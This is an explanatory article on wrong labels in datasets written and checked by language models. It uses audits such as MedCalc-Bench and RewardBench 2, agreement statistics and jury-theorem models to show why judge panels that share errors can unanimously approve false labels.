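# Wrong labels in model-made datasets, and why judge models can agree on them

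## How do models come to write and check the labels in a dataset?

A labelled dataset is a collection of items, such as questions, database queries or pairs of answers. Each item has a label, which is the answer, class, score or preference that the dataset records as correct. Developers use these datasets to train and test language models. People once wrote nearly all the labels, but now a language model often writes them and other language models check them.

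The true label of an item is the one that would be right by the best available standard outside the models, such as an expert, an authoritative source or a computation. The recorded label can differ from it. Label noise refers both to recorded labels that differ from the true ones and to the pattern in which they differ. For example, one item in JudgeBench, a test for models that grade answers, has a hawk drop its prey from a height of 180 metres. The prey falls along the parabola y = 180 − x²/45, and the question is how far it travels. Integrating along the curve gives 209.1 metres, but the recorded label is 198.7. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) traced the error to an earlier dataset, MMLU-Pro, whose makers had a language model add wrong options to an existing problem. One of those wrong options was then marked as the correct answer, and the error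 carried over into JudgeBench.

The most obvious reason to give this work to models is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference label (a person's verdict on which of two replies is better) costs about $1.30. That is a low-end estimate from one crowdsourcing project, and it covers only labour. The model-made equivalent cost about one cent, which covered a conversation, two candidate replies and 32 votes by a judge model on which reply was better. Experts are also scarce and slow, and *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) finds that this motivated many earlier studies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the practice: that models can stand in for human judges, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. The prices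 above are relevant to the last assumption. Developers often use agreement among models as evidence for the first two.

### From generator to dataset

A generator is the model that writes an item, its label or both. A judge is a model that decides whether a label or an answer is right, or how good it is. Its verdict can be a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two or more answers (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts a developer combines, usually by majority vote. The combined verdict is the panel's consensus, which is unanimous when every judge gives the same verdict.

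Usually, a generator model writes items with labels, judge models accept or reject them, and the developer keeps the items with enough agreement and uses them to train or test other models. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, describe a pipeline used in industry. It produces questions about a table modelled on a telecom company's customer records, each with a query in the database language SQL that should answer it. GPT-5.4 writes the questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each write a query independently, and the item passes if at least two of the queries return the same rows. Items without a match go to a debate of up to two rounds, with OpenAI's o1 as the deciding judge. Finally, GPT-4o mini reads the question, the query and the top ten rows of the result, and grades how faithfully the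 query answers the question.

Of 1,598 records, 1,482 passed the consensus and debate stages. These are used in an evaluation system and in the training data for in-house models, so a wrong label can harm both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that every stage is imperfect and that full human review "does not scale".

Many pipelines simply generate data and then filter it, which *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), on German law, calls the standard recipe for synthetic training data. In that paper, a generator wrote 31,777 question-and-answer pairs from statutes, and a model reviewer with access only to the statute text cut them to 23,905. The reviewer could discard pairs but not repair them. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) uses two judges, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5. An item must pass three yes-or-no tests, one of them for factual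 errors in the answer, and then average at least 8 points out of 12 from the two judges. The points reward qualities such as educational value, specificity and sound logic, which a false answer can also have, so catching false answers depends mostly on the yes-or-no test for factual errors.

### The factuality labels of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark for reward models, which score answers. Developers use those scores to steer the training of other models. Most items in the benchmark have a prompt and four answers, one labelled correct and three labelled incorrect. A reward model earns the point if it gives the answer labelled correct the highest score. The factuality part has 475 such items, and their labels are reportedly based on agreement between two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude.

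Malik and colleagues write in their main text that two models independently judged the accuracy of the answers, that an answer received a label only if both agreed, and that the team spot-checked examples. Their appendix describes the procedure in more detail. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. The team then assembled sets of four answers, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 picked the most accurate one in each set. The team discarded items where Claude's pick differed from GPT-4o's label, which removed around 30%. This is a little weaker than getting two independent verdicts on every answer, because Claude only had to judge its pick more accurate than the other three answers, not accurate in itself.

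The labels also rest on evidence other than the two judges' verdicts. In 269 items, the incorrect answers came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, which is a separate reason to think those answers are wrong. In another 213, the incorrect answers arose naturally, and the evidence against them is the judges' verdicts plus the spot-check. (The two figures add up to 482, slightly more than the published 475.) GPT-4o also graded some answers that it had written.

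On the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.3% on factuality, although every item in that part had passed a check by the same model. The prompts differed, so this is not an exact retest, but it suggests that Claude's verdict depends a good deal on how it is asked. Land and Bikel, the first of whom also co-wrote RewardBench 2, used the answers of 114 models to look for suspicious labels and flagged 37 of 380 factuality items. They examined 20 by hand and judged about half to be real errors. In one, the prompt is "Describe frozen Venusian planet", and the answer recorded as correct explains that Venus is hot. Their method flags an item when stronger models tend to reject its label, so it would miss a wrong label that strong models accept.

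Malik and colleagues checked every item in the mathematics part by hand, because even the best models of the time were unreliable at mathematics. They did not do this for the factuality part.

### Three kinds of label noise

How much a second judge helps depends on the pattern of the errors. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, gives the standard classification of these patterns. Here y is the true label, ỹ is the recorded label and x is the item.

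The simplest pattern of label errors is the random flip, or symmetric noise. Every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, and the errors spread evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and τ = 0.18, each of the nine wrong classes receives 2% of the items from a given true class. An annotator who occasionally hits the wrong key produces something close to this.

With class-dependent noise, the probability that an item is recorded as class j depends on its true class i, written P(ỹ = j | y = i). *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who look at low-resolution pictures and label trucks as automobiles. They are much less likely to label a blurry truck as a frog.

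In item-dependent noise (the literature says "instance-dependent"), the probability of a wrong label depends on the item x as well as its true class, and is written P(ỹ = j | y = i, x). Two items of the same class can therefore have very different chances of being mislabelled. In the telecom pipeline, for example, one column of the table holds income grades, and E and z are valid codes. When GPT-4o mini, the judge, saw one of these codes in a query's results, it tended to assume that grades run only from A to D and to flag the query for including invalid ones. By Liu and colleagues' own classification of the errors, this mistake accounts for 98 of the 148 correct queries that the judge wrongly flagged in a hand-labelled set.

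A second judge will probably not repeat a random slip, so comparing verdicts exposes it. But any judge with the same belief about income grades will flag the same queries, so the comparison won't show whether that belief is wrong. Error correlation measures how much more often two models err on the same items than independent models with the same accuracy would.

### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

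Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is common. Two judges who each accept 90% of items at random, without reading any, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. P_e is the product of the two judges' rates for each verdict, summed over all verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes it as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is excluded.

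Kappa can be calculated for human raters from Liu and colleagues' data. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, 192 as faithful and 42 as unfaithful. An outside annotator who had not seen their labels agreed with 95.7% of them. If the annotator used the two labels in the same proportions, 82% and 18%, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.705. Kappa is then (0.957 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) = 0.85, which matches the published figure.

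Raw agreement and kappa can rank the same raters differently. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 80% of comparisons of helpfulness, with a kappa of 0.58, while two judge models agreed on 84%, with a kappa of only 0.44. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 52% for the people and 71% for the models, whose verdicts were more lopsided. (The two pairs rated different samples, and the people rated only 50 items.) Agreement can be well above kappa even for good judges. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the recorded verdicts of the benchmark MT-Bench 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. But when one class dominates, kappa can be low even for raters who agree on nearly everything. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also points out that chance agreement has to be calculated from a model of how the raters would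 have behaved, because nobody observes it directly.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right by the true label. The formulas for raw agreement and kappa don't use the true label, so both measures can stay the same when accuracy changes. In a constructed example, two judges vote on 1,000 labels from a generator in each of two datasets. Each judge casts the same votes in both, and the datasets differ only in how many labels are wrong.

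| | Items | Wrong labels, dataset A | Wrong labels, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 895 | 10 | 120 |
| Judges split | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Both judges reject | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy of each judge | | 96% | 85% |

(The last two rows assume that the split votes divide evenly between the judges.) If a developer keeps whatever both judges accept, 1% of the labels in the resulting dataset are wrong in the first case and 13% in the second. No statistic computed from the votes can distinguish the two cases, because the votes are the same. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which studies models that read company filings for debt covenants, derives the same result for yes-or-no labels in general. If all the models make the same error, their outputs are exactly what they would be if the true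 label were the opposite and no model had erred.

Developers use agreement between judge models to validate their filters. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the judge GLM-5.2 screened records of AI agents at work and kept 2,871 of them as training examples. As validation, GPT-6 Sol judged a random sample of 100 records and gave the same overall decision on 91%. The paper takes this as support for model-based checking as a practical filter and as evidence that the choice between the two judges matters little. The second conclusion follows from the figure, but the first also assumes that the judges do not share their mistakes. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which concerns random error, rather than validity, which concerns systematic error. Chehbouni and colleagues make this distinction using measurement theory.

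Agreement among judge models is some evidence that a label is right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate. The standard of correctness came from 100 people's judgments of each pair. The models' majority verdict was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and on 90.9% of the 319 where they were unanimous. All nine gave the same wrong verdict on the remaining 29 of those 319, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have done so on almost none.

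## What kinds of label errors do models make, and how many?

Audits of model-made labels report error rates from below 1% to about 50%. Models make few errors when they only have to compare an answer with a reference answer supplied by a person or another model. They make many more when labeling requires specialist knowledge or fine distinctions between classes. The damage also depends on the pattern of the errors, because a model trained on the labels can average out scattered errors but not consistent ones.

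### The clinical-calculator benchmark

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a language model can work out a medical score from a patient's record. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 test items in the benchmark's original version, which covers 55 calculations.

Each label came from three steps. GPT-3.5 matched patient records to suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the necessary values from the record, and a Python script calculated a score from them. The benchmark's makers wrote the scripts themselves and reviewed the test items by hand, but errors occurred at every step.

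GPT-4 sometimes took a wrong value from the record. One question asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure used to assess acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre by which albumin falls below 4. The record gives no albumin level, so GPT-4 entered the haemoglobin level, 17.1, which is physiologically impossible for albumin. This made the correction 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75 and the label 30 − 32.75 = −2.75.

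Some scripts had the wrong calculation logic. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one value twice and so inflated the score. A person rather than a model wrote that script, but its error went into the same labels.

Other questions have no answer. One asks for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was severely low. The formula still returned a number, 139.392, where the right label would be "not available". (The anion-gap question has no answer either, since the albumin level is missing.)

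In the first step of the audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked each label five times, given the record, the question and the values used to calculate it. An item counted as a likely error if the model rejected the label in at least four runs. This flagged 279 items (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculations. A physician reviewed seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

The same model then recomputed every score from the record and question alone, and could answer that the score was not computable. It again ran five times, and a new label usually needed four matching answers. This produced new labels for 887 items. The new score differed from the old by more than 5% in 220 of them, and the new label was "not available" in another 66. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

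Three physicians answered 50 of these 286 disputed items, one physician per item, without seeing either label. The original label matched the physician's answer on 10 of the 50 (20%), and the recomputed label matched on 37 (74%). The team picked the 50 from the items where the two labels differed most, so the 20% is not the accuracy of the whole benchmark.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely wrong or impossible to compute, but "at least" is a little too strong. The physicians sided with the original label in a fifth of the disputed items they saw, and if that share held for all 286, about 22% of the test set would be wrong. But that estimate leaves out any errors among the 160 items on which the five runs did not agree, and any errors that the original label and Gemini share. The close match between 26.6% and 27.3% adds less support than it seems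 to, because both figures come from the same model.

Some items may have no single true label. To convert methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine, older US guidance multiplies high doses by 12, while current guidance uses 4.7. Other records cover weeks of treatment, and the question doesn't specify which day's score to give.

### Error rates in other datasets

Error rates are low when labeling requires only a comparison. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Nemotron-Super-v1.5 judged answers against reference answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 samples. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini graded a smaller model's answers to math problems. Master's students, who had a reference answer, agreed with 90.9% to 94.8% of its verdicts, depending on the dataset.

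For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models know their own limits, one author checked 420 items that models had written and verified. The author disagreed with 42 of the automated labels, but on a second look classed only one as a genuine labelling error. The other 41 disagreements came from faulty extraction of a model's answer or from ambiguous items. That gives an error rate of 0.24%, although someone using the dataset might well count a badly extracted answer as a wrong label too.

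Error rates are higher when the model has to supply the facts. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to write medical questions and answers for training. One clinician examined 60 items from an early version and found factual errors in six (10%, 95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). Two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, each caught only three of the six. *DisastQA* (2026), a benchmark on disaster management, reports factual inaccuracies in 15–20% of model-written drafts, which human annotators then corrected.

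Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested a judge on TRIVIA+, their dataset of answers that models wrote from source documents. The judge, a commercial model they don't name, decided whether the documents supported each answer. Its labels were 74.9% accurate when measured against the votes of up to six human annotators per sentence. The team made the dataset hard by selecting questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the known answer, and some documents run to tens of thousands of characters. Individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after training, so the judge may have been roughly as good as one trained person.

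With preference labels, people often disagree about the true label. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used three model votes to decide which of two corrections of a text was better. Four people then rated 50 pairs on which the votes were unanimous and 50 on which they were split. The people reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs, and the models' label matched it on 24 of those (77.4%). They reached a consensus on 19 of the split pairs, and the label matched it on 11 (57.9%). The samples are small, but a good many labels were wrong even when the models' votes were unanimous.

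Unanimous votes did much better on product data at Amazon. For *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues had a model generate 12,726 product descriptions, each with a stated attribute such as "colour: silver" and a label saying whether the text shows this to be correct, incorrect or unknown. Seven judge models voted on every label under three different prompts, giving 21 votes per label. Where the majority rejected the generator's label, an expert decided. An expert also checked 400 labels that the majority had accepted and overturned 12. None of the 12 was among the 100 labels in that sample with unanimous votes, though finding no errors in 100 labels is still compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. *SynthAVE* estimates from these checks that 9.5% of the generator's labels were wrong. The judges had an easier job here than in medicine because all the evidence they needed was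 in the product text.

### Errors cluster in certain classes

Error rates can differ widely between classes, which an overall rate doesn't show. In the product data, 2.7% of the "correct" labels were wrong, compared with 7.2% of the "unknown" labels and 20.7% of the "incorrect" ones. The "incorrect" labels make up 18% of the dataset but account for about half of these errors.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, looked at this pattern in detail. They had Llama-3-70b label four datasets that already had trusted labels. Without examples in the prompt, it was wrong on 8% of sentences when it had to tell financial forecasts from statements of fact. The rate was 24% for the topics of newsgroup posts and 30% for types of question. It reached 49% on SemEval, where the model must choose which of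 nine relations, such as cause and effect or component and whole, holds between two nouns in a sentence. GPT-4o was wrong on 39% of the SemEval labels. (The paper's tables of these figures carry the caption "noise ratio", but the numbers in them are accuracies, so the error rates here are 100% minus those numbers.)

The team then compared the SemEval labels from Llama-3-70b with two kinds of artificial noise at about the same overall rate. One flipped half the labels at random, and the other moved half of them to the next class in the list. In both, every class had an error rate close to 50%. Llama's error rate varied much more from class to class, and its wrong labels reflected relationships between the classes. GPT-4 confused classes in a similar pattern. Ye, Zhang and colleagues judge that model-made noise is closer to real-world noise than to either artificial kind. Their example of real-world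 noise came from 164 expert-written labelling rules, which got about 16% of the labels wrong.

### Why clustered errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose there are two versions of a dataset of 1,000 patient records, with 100 records for each of ten scores. In both versions, 10% of the labels are wrong.

In the first version, the model that reads the records makes random errors, so ten of the 100 labels for each score are wrong, some too high and some too low. A learner picks the rule that fits the most records. The correct formula fits 90 of the 100, and no other formula fits nearly as many because the errors follow no pattern. The learner therefore learns ten correct formulas and makes almost no mistakes on 1,000 new records.

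In the second version, the model reads every value correctly, but one of the ten scripts counts a value twice, so all 100 labels for that score are wrong in the same way. The faulty formula fits those labels perfectly. The learner gets nine scores right and one wrong, so it makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 new records. More data from the same pipeline will also fit the faulty formula, so it won't correct the error.

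The same reasoning gives a threshold for labels that are classes. With enough data, a learner predicts whichever class the dataset records most often for a given kind of item. With random flips at a rate τ among K classes, the true class stays in front as long as

$$1-\tau > \frac{\tau}{K-1}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tau < 1-\frac{1}{K}$$

With nine classes, up to 89% of the labels can be wrong before the true class stops being the most common label, provided the errors are spread evenly across the other classes. If all the errors go to a single class, the true class loses its lead at an error rate of τ = 50%. These limits apply within each recognisable kind of item, so a dataset with 10% errors overall can still teach a false rule about a tenth of its items if the errors are concentrated there.

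Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, as a classifier on different versions of the SemEval labels and tested it on correct ones:

| Training labels | Share of training labels correct | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Half flipped at random | 50% | 65% |
| From GPT-4o | 61% | 59% |
| From Llama-3-70b | 51% | 52% |
| Half moved to the next class | 50% | 41% |

When labels were flipped at random, the classifier became more accurate than its training labels, though still well short of perfect, which is unsurprising with only 1,749 training sentences. With model-made labels, it was about as accurate as the labels themselves, so the label errors barely averaged out. When half the labels were moved to the next class, the labels were split evenly between the true class and its neighbour, so the classifier had no majority to follow.

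Clustered errors can also distort a judge's measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt was an extended version of the one used to make the model-made TRIVIA+ labels. Its accuracy was 73.8% against the human labels but 93.0% against the model-made ones, because it made many of the same errors they contained. When the team instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the judge's measured accuracy fell to 65.6%.

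Their training experiment provides opposing evidence. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.66 with clean training labels and 0.63 with random flips. It scored between 0.63 and 0.64 with three kinds of item-dependent noise, including the judge's own labels. The team found no significant difference between random and item-dependent noise. Perhaps the errors rarely formed a majority within any group of items that the detector could recognise. If so, we would expect little difference, given the threshold above.

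*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that when a checker's verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, consistent errors in those verdicts can slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending on the type of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error.

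## Why can several judges agree on a wrong label?

A developer who has five judges check a label assumes that if one judge makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. This works when the judges make mistakes independently, but if they tend to err on the same items, a panel can unanimously approve hundreds of wrong labels. Probability theory gives a formula for the number of such labels.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

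In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published an argument for majority voting. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of choosing the right one, independently of the others. Then the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than that of a smaller one (for odd group sizes), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

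Take five judges who are each right 80% of the time. Their majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421$$

If five judges make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 98.0% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem predicts this improvement only when each judge is right more than half the time. If each of the five judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

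Unanimous votes are more reliable still. All five judges are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and all five are right with probability 0.328, so about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the general formula. If M independent judges are each right with probability p, a unanimous verdict is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^M).

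### Judges who never confer can still err together

Judges' errors are independent if knowing that one judge erred on an item doesn't change the probability that another did. Errors can fail to be independent even when judges never see each other's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can have common causes even when no vote influences another. Jurors hear the same witnesses and may share concepts and habits of reasoning, so if a witness is misleading, many of them will make the same mistake. Judge models can likewise share training text, and they usually read the same prompt and the same item.

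Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately so that a fault in one version won't make the whole system fail. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Most of their programs failed on some inputs, and they failed at the same time significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault accounted for most of these joint failures. Other researchers identify ambiguities and omissions in the specification as an important source of shared faults, and an ambiguous labelling instruction could similarly lead a panel of judges to make the same mistakes.

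Error correlation between two judges is the ordinary correlation coefficient r between their error scores, where a judge scores 1 on each item it gets wrong and 0 on each item it gets right. Independent judges have r = 0, and judges that err on exactly the same items have r = 1. If two judges are each 80% accurate, they both err on 4% of items when they are independent, and on 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4% when r = 0.4.

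### A hidden difficulty for each item

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) models a panel of judges with four inputs: the number of judges M, their mean accuracy a, their error correlation r, and the probability s that a judge who errs picks the shared wrong answer.

In this model, each item has a hidden difficulty, represented by the chance p that any one judge gets it right. Across items, p follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean a and a second number k that controls how tightly the values of p cluster around that mean. Given an item's p, the judges answer independently. A judge who errs gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other judge gives.

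The judges are therefore independent on any given item but correlated over the dataset as a whole, because one judge's error is a sign that the item is hard. The value of k follows from r, as an appendix to *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows. The covariance between two judges' errors equals the variance of p, which for this distribution is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). The variance of one judge's errors is a(1 − a). Dividing the first by the second gives

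$$r = \frac{1}{k+1}, \quad \text{so} \quad k = \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

As r approaches zero, k grows without limit, every item becomes equally difficult, and the model turns back into Condorcet's.

With a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, k is 1.5. Each judge then has a better than 90% chance of being right on about 54% of items. On about 15%, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so a majority vote is wrong more often than a single judge. If p is 0.3, for example, one judge is wrong 70% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time.

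This limits what a bigger panel can do. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, studied voters who copy one another, which leads to the same distribution of votes. They prove that as the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which p is above one half. In this example that limit is 85%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty as a tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. Judges are plausibly independent only after we hold fixed everything that influences them jointly, but some of those fixed circumstances will be misleading, and in those the judges do worse than chance.

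### The shared-error floor

The shared-error floor is the share of items on which all judges give the same wrong answer, so that their votes can't reveal the error. For an item with a given p, all M judges err with probability (1 − p)^M, and all of them then choose the shared wrong answer with probability s^M. Averaging over the items gives

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \, \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]$$

Since p follows a Beta distribution with parameters ak and (1 − a)k, 1 − p follows one with the two parameters swapped. Its average M-th power is a standard result, written with the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to fractions:

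$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big] = \frac{\Gamma((1-a)k+M)\,\Gamma(k)}{\Gamma((1-a)k)\,\Gamma(k+M)}$$

The rule Γ(x + 1) = xΓ(x) turns this into a simple product, and the formula becomes

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}$$

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next judge errs, given that all the previous judges have erred. For a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the first five factors are 20%, 52%, 66%, 73% and 78%. They rise because an item that earlier judges got wrong is probably a hard one, so the next judge is more likely to err on it too. If the judges erred independently, every factor would be 20%, which is why the independent calculation gives such a tiny number.

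### A worked example with 10,000 items

Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question about 10,000 items, with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.4. Only one wrong answer is possible, so s = 1. The floor is then

$$\frac{0.3}{1.5}\times\frac{1.3}{2.5}\times\frac{2.3}{3.5}\times\frac{3.3}{4.5}\times\frac{4.3}{5.5} = 0.0392$$

or about 392 items. The same model gives the rest of the votes:

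| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges right | 3,277 | 5,680 |
| Four right | 4,096 | 1,638 |
| Three right | 2,048 | 1,014 |
| Two right | 512 | 729 |
| One right | 64 | 547 |
| None right | 3 | 392 |
| Majority right | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 6.5% |

The four extra judges raise accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points over a single judge, compared with 14.2 points under independence.

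Now suppose the developer keeps only the items with a unanimous vote. When the judges' errors are correlated, 1,668 of the majority's labels are wrong. The filter removes 1,276 of these and leaves 392. It also discards about 2,650 items that the majority labelled correctly. The error rate still falls from 16.7% to 6.5%, but if the errors were independent, the same filter would remove all but 3 of 579 wrong labels.

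The filtered dataset also looks much cleaner than it is, because all five judges voted for every label in it. A developer who assumes the judges err independently would expect about six wrong labels among the 6,072 that remain, but there are 392. A sixth judge of the same kind would help little, because it would repeat the error on 82% of those 392. Adding five more judges would still leave 178 wrong labels that all ten agree on, or 3.6% of the unanimous labels. If the ten judges were independent, we would expect none.

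Correlated judges can look better than independent ones because they agree more often. In this example, they are unanimous on 61% of items, compared with only 33% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent judges are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. They call a shortage of split votes a "dissent deficit" and treat it as a possible sign that judges are not independent, although easy items and judges with unequal accuracy can also produce one.

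### When there are many possible wrong answers

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so judges who get it wrong all agree. If a question has many possible answers, judges can all be wrong and still disagree, and the disagreement reveals an error. The possibility of disagreement multiplies the number of unanimously wrong items by s^M. In the worked example, that number falls from 392 at s = 1 to 231 at s = 0.9 and 12 at s = 0.5.

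Kohli's nine judges chose among three labels for each pair of sentences, so each pair had two possible wrong labels. All nine erred on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. They split between the two wrong labels on 22 of those pairs and agreed on the same wrong label on the other 29. In the model, this corresponds to an s of about 0.94, which means that erring judges nearly always chose the same wrong label.

Scattered errors also make the vote more accurate, because the right answer can win by being the most common, without needing a majority. If no two judges ever gave the same wrong answer, two right votes out of five would be enough. The most common answer in the example would then be right on 90.6% of items instead of 83.3%.

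Some questions have several tempting wrong answers. For these, Liu replaces s^M with the sum s₁^M + s₂^M + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the errors that go to each popular wrong answer. If the errors split evenly between two wrong answers, about 24 items in the example get a unanimous wrong label. The refined formula's predictions were off by an average of about one percentage point across seven benchmarks.

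Agreement also depends on how the developer puts the question to the judges. A panel that can only accept or reject a label has just one possible wrong verdict, so s is 1 even if the question itself has a thousand wrong answers. If five judges answer the question themselves, they might give five different wrong answers, which would be a clear warning. The same five might all accept the generator's wrong answer if they are asked only to check it.

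### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviewing several people in one household gives less information than interviewing the same number of strangers.

Let v be the variance of one judge's result, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The share of M judges who are right is the average of M such results. Its variance contains M terms of size v, one for each judge, and M(M − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair:

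$$\frac{Mv + M(M-1)rv}{M^2} = v\,\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}$$

With m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

$$\text{effective number of votes} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)r}$$

If judges have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are equivalent to approaches 1/r as the number of judges M grows, but never exceeds it. With r = 0.4, five judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent votes and ten to 2.2, and however many judges there are, the total never exceeds 2.5. By this measure, Kohli's nine judges, with an average correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

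The figure is a useful warning, but it only describes how much the share of correct votes varies. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right or how many errors are unanimous. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a study of models that give stock-trading advice, makes the general point that the chance of three judges all being right can't be calculated from how they behave in pairs.

### Hard items and shared false beliefs

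Two panels of judges can have the same accuracy and the same error correlation for different reasons. In one, the judges err together because some items are hard for all of them, such as a blurred scan on which each judge has to guess at a digit. In the other, the judges have learned the same false claim, perhaps from the same source, and may not be uncertain about the items they get wrong.

Two artificial panels show how much this matters. Both have five judges with a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, as in the worked example, so both have 1.9 effective votes. In the "hard items" panel, the judges are always right on 61.5% of items. On the rest, each judge is right 48% of the time, which is close to guessing, independently of the others. In the "shared source" panel, all the judges copy the answer of one common source on 40% of items, and that source is right 80% of the time. On the other 60%, they answer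 independently, again with 80% accuracy.

| Panel | Majority right | Unanimously wrong items, of 10,000 | Unanimous labels that are wrong | Unanimously wrong items with ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94.2% | 3 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Hard items | 79.3% | 146 | 2.3% | 6 |
| Beta model | 83.3% | 392 | 6.5% | 178 |
| Shared source | 88.5% | 802 | 13.4% | 800 |

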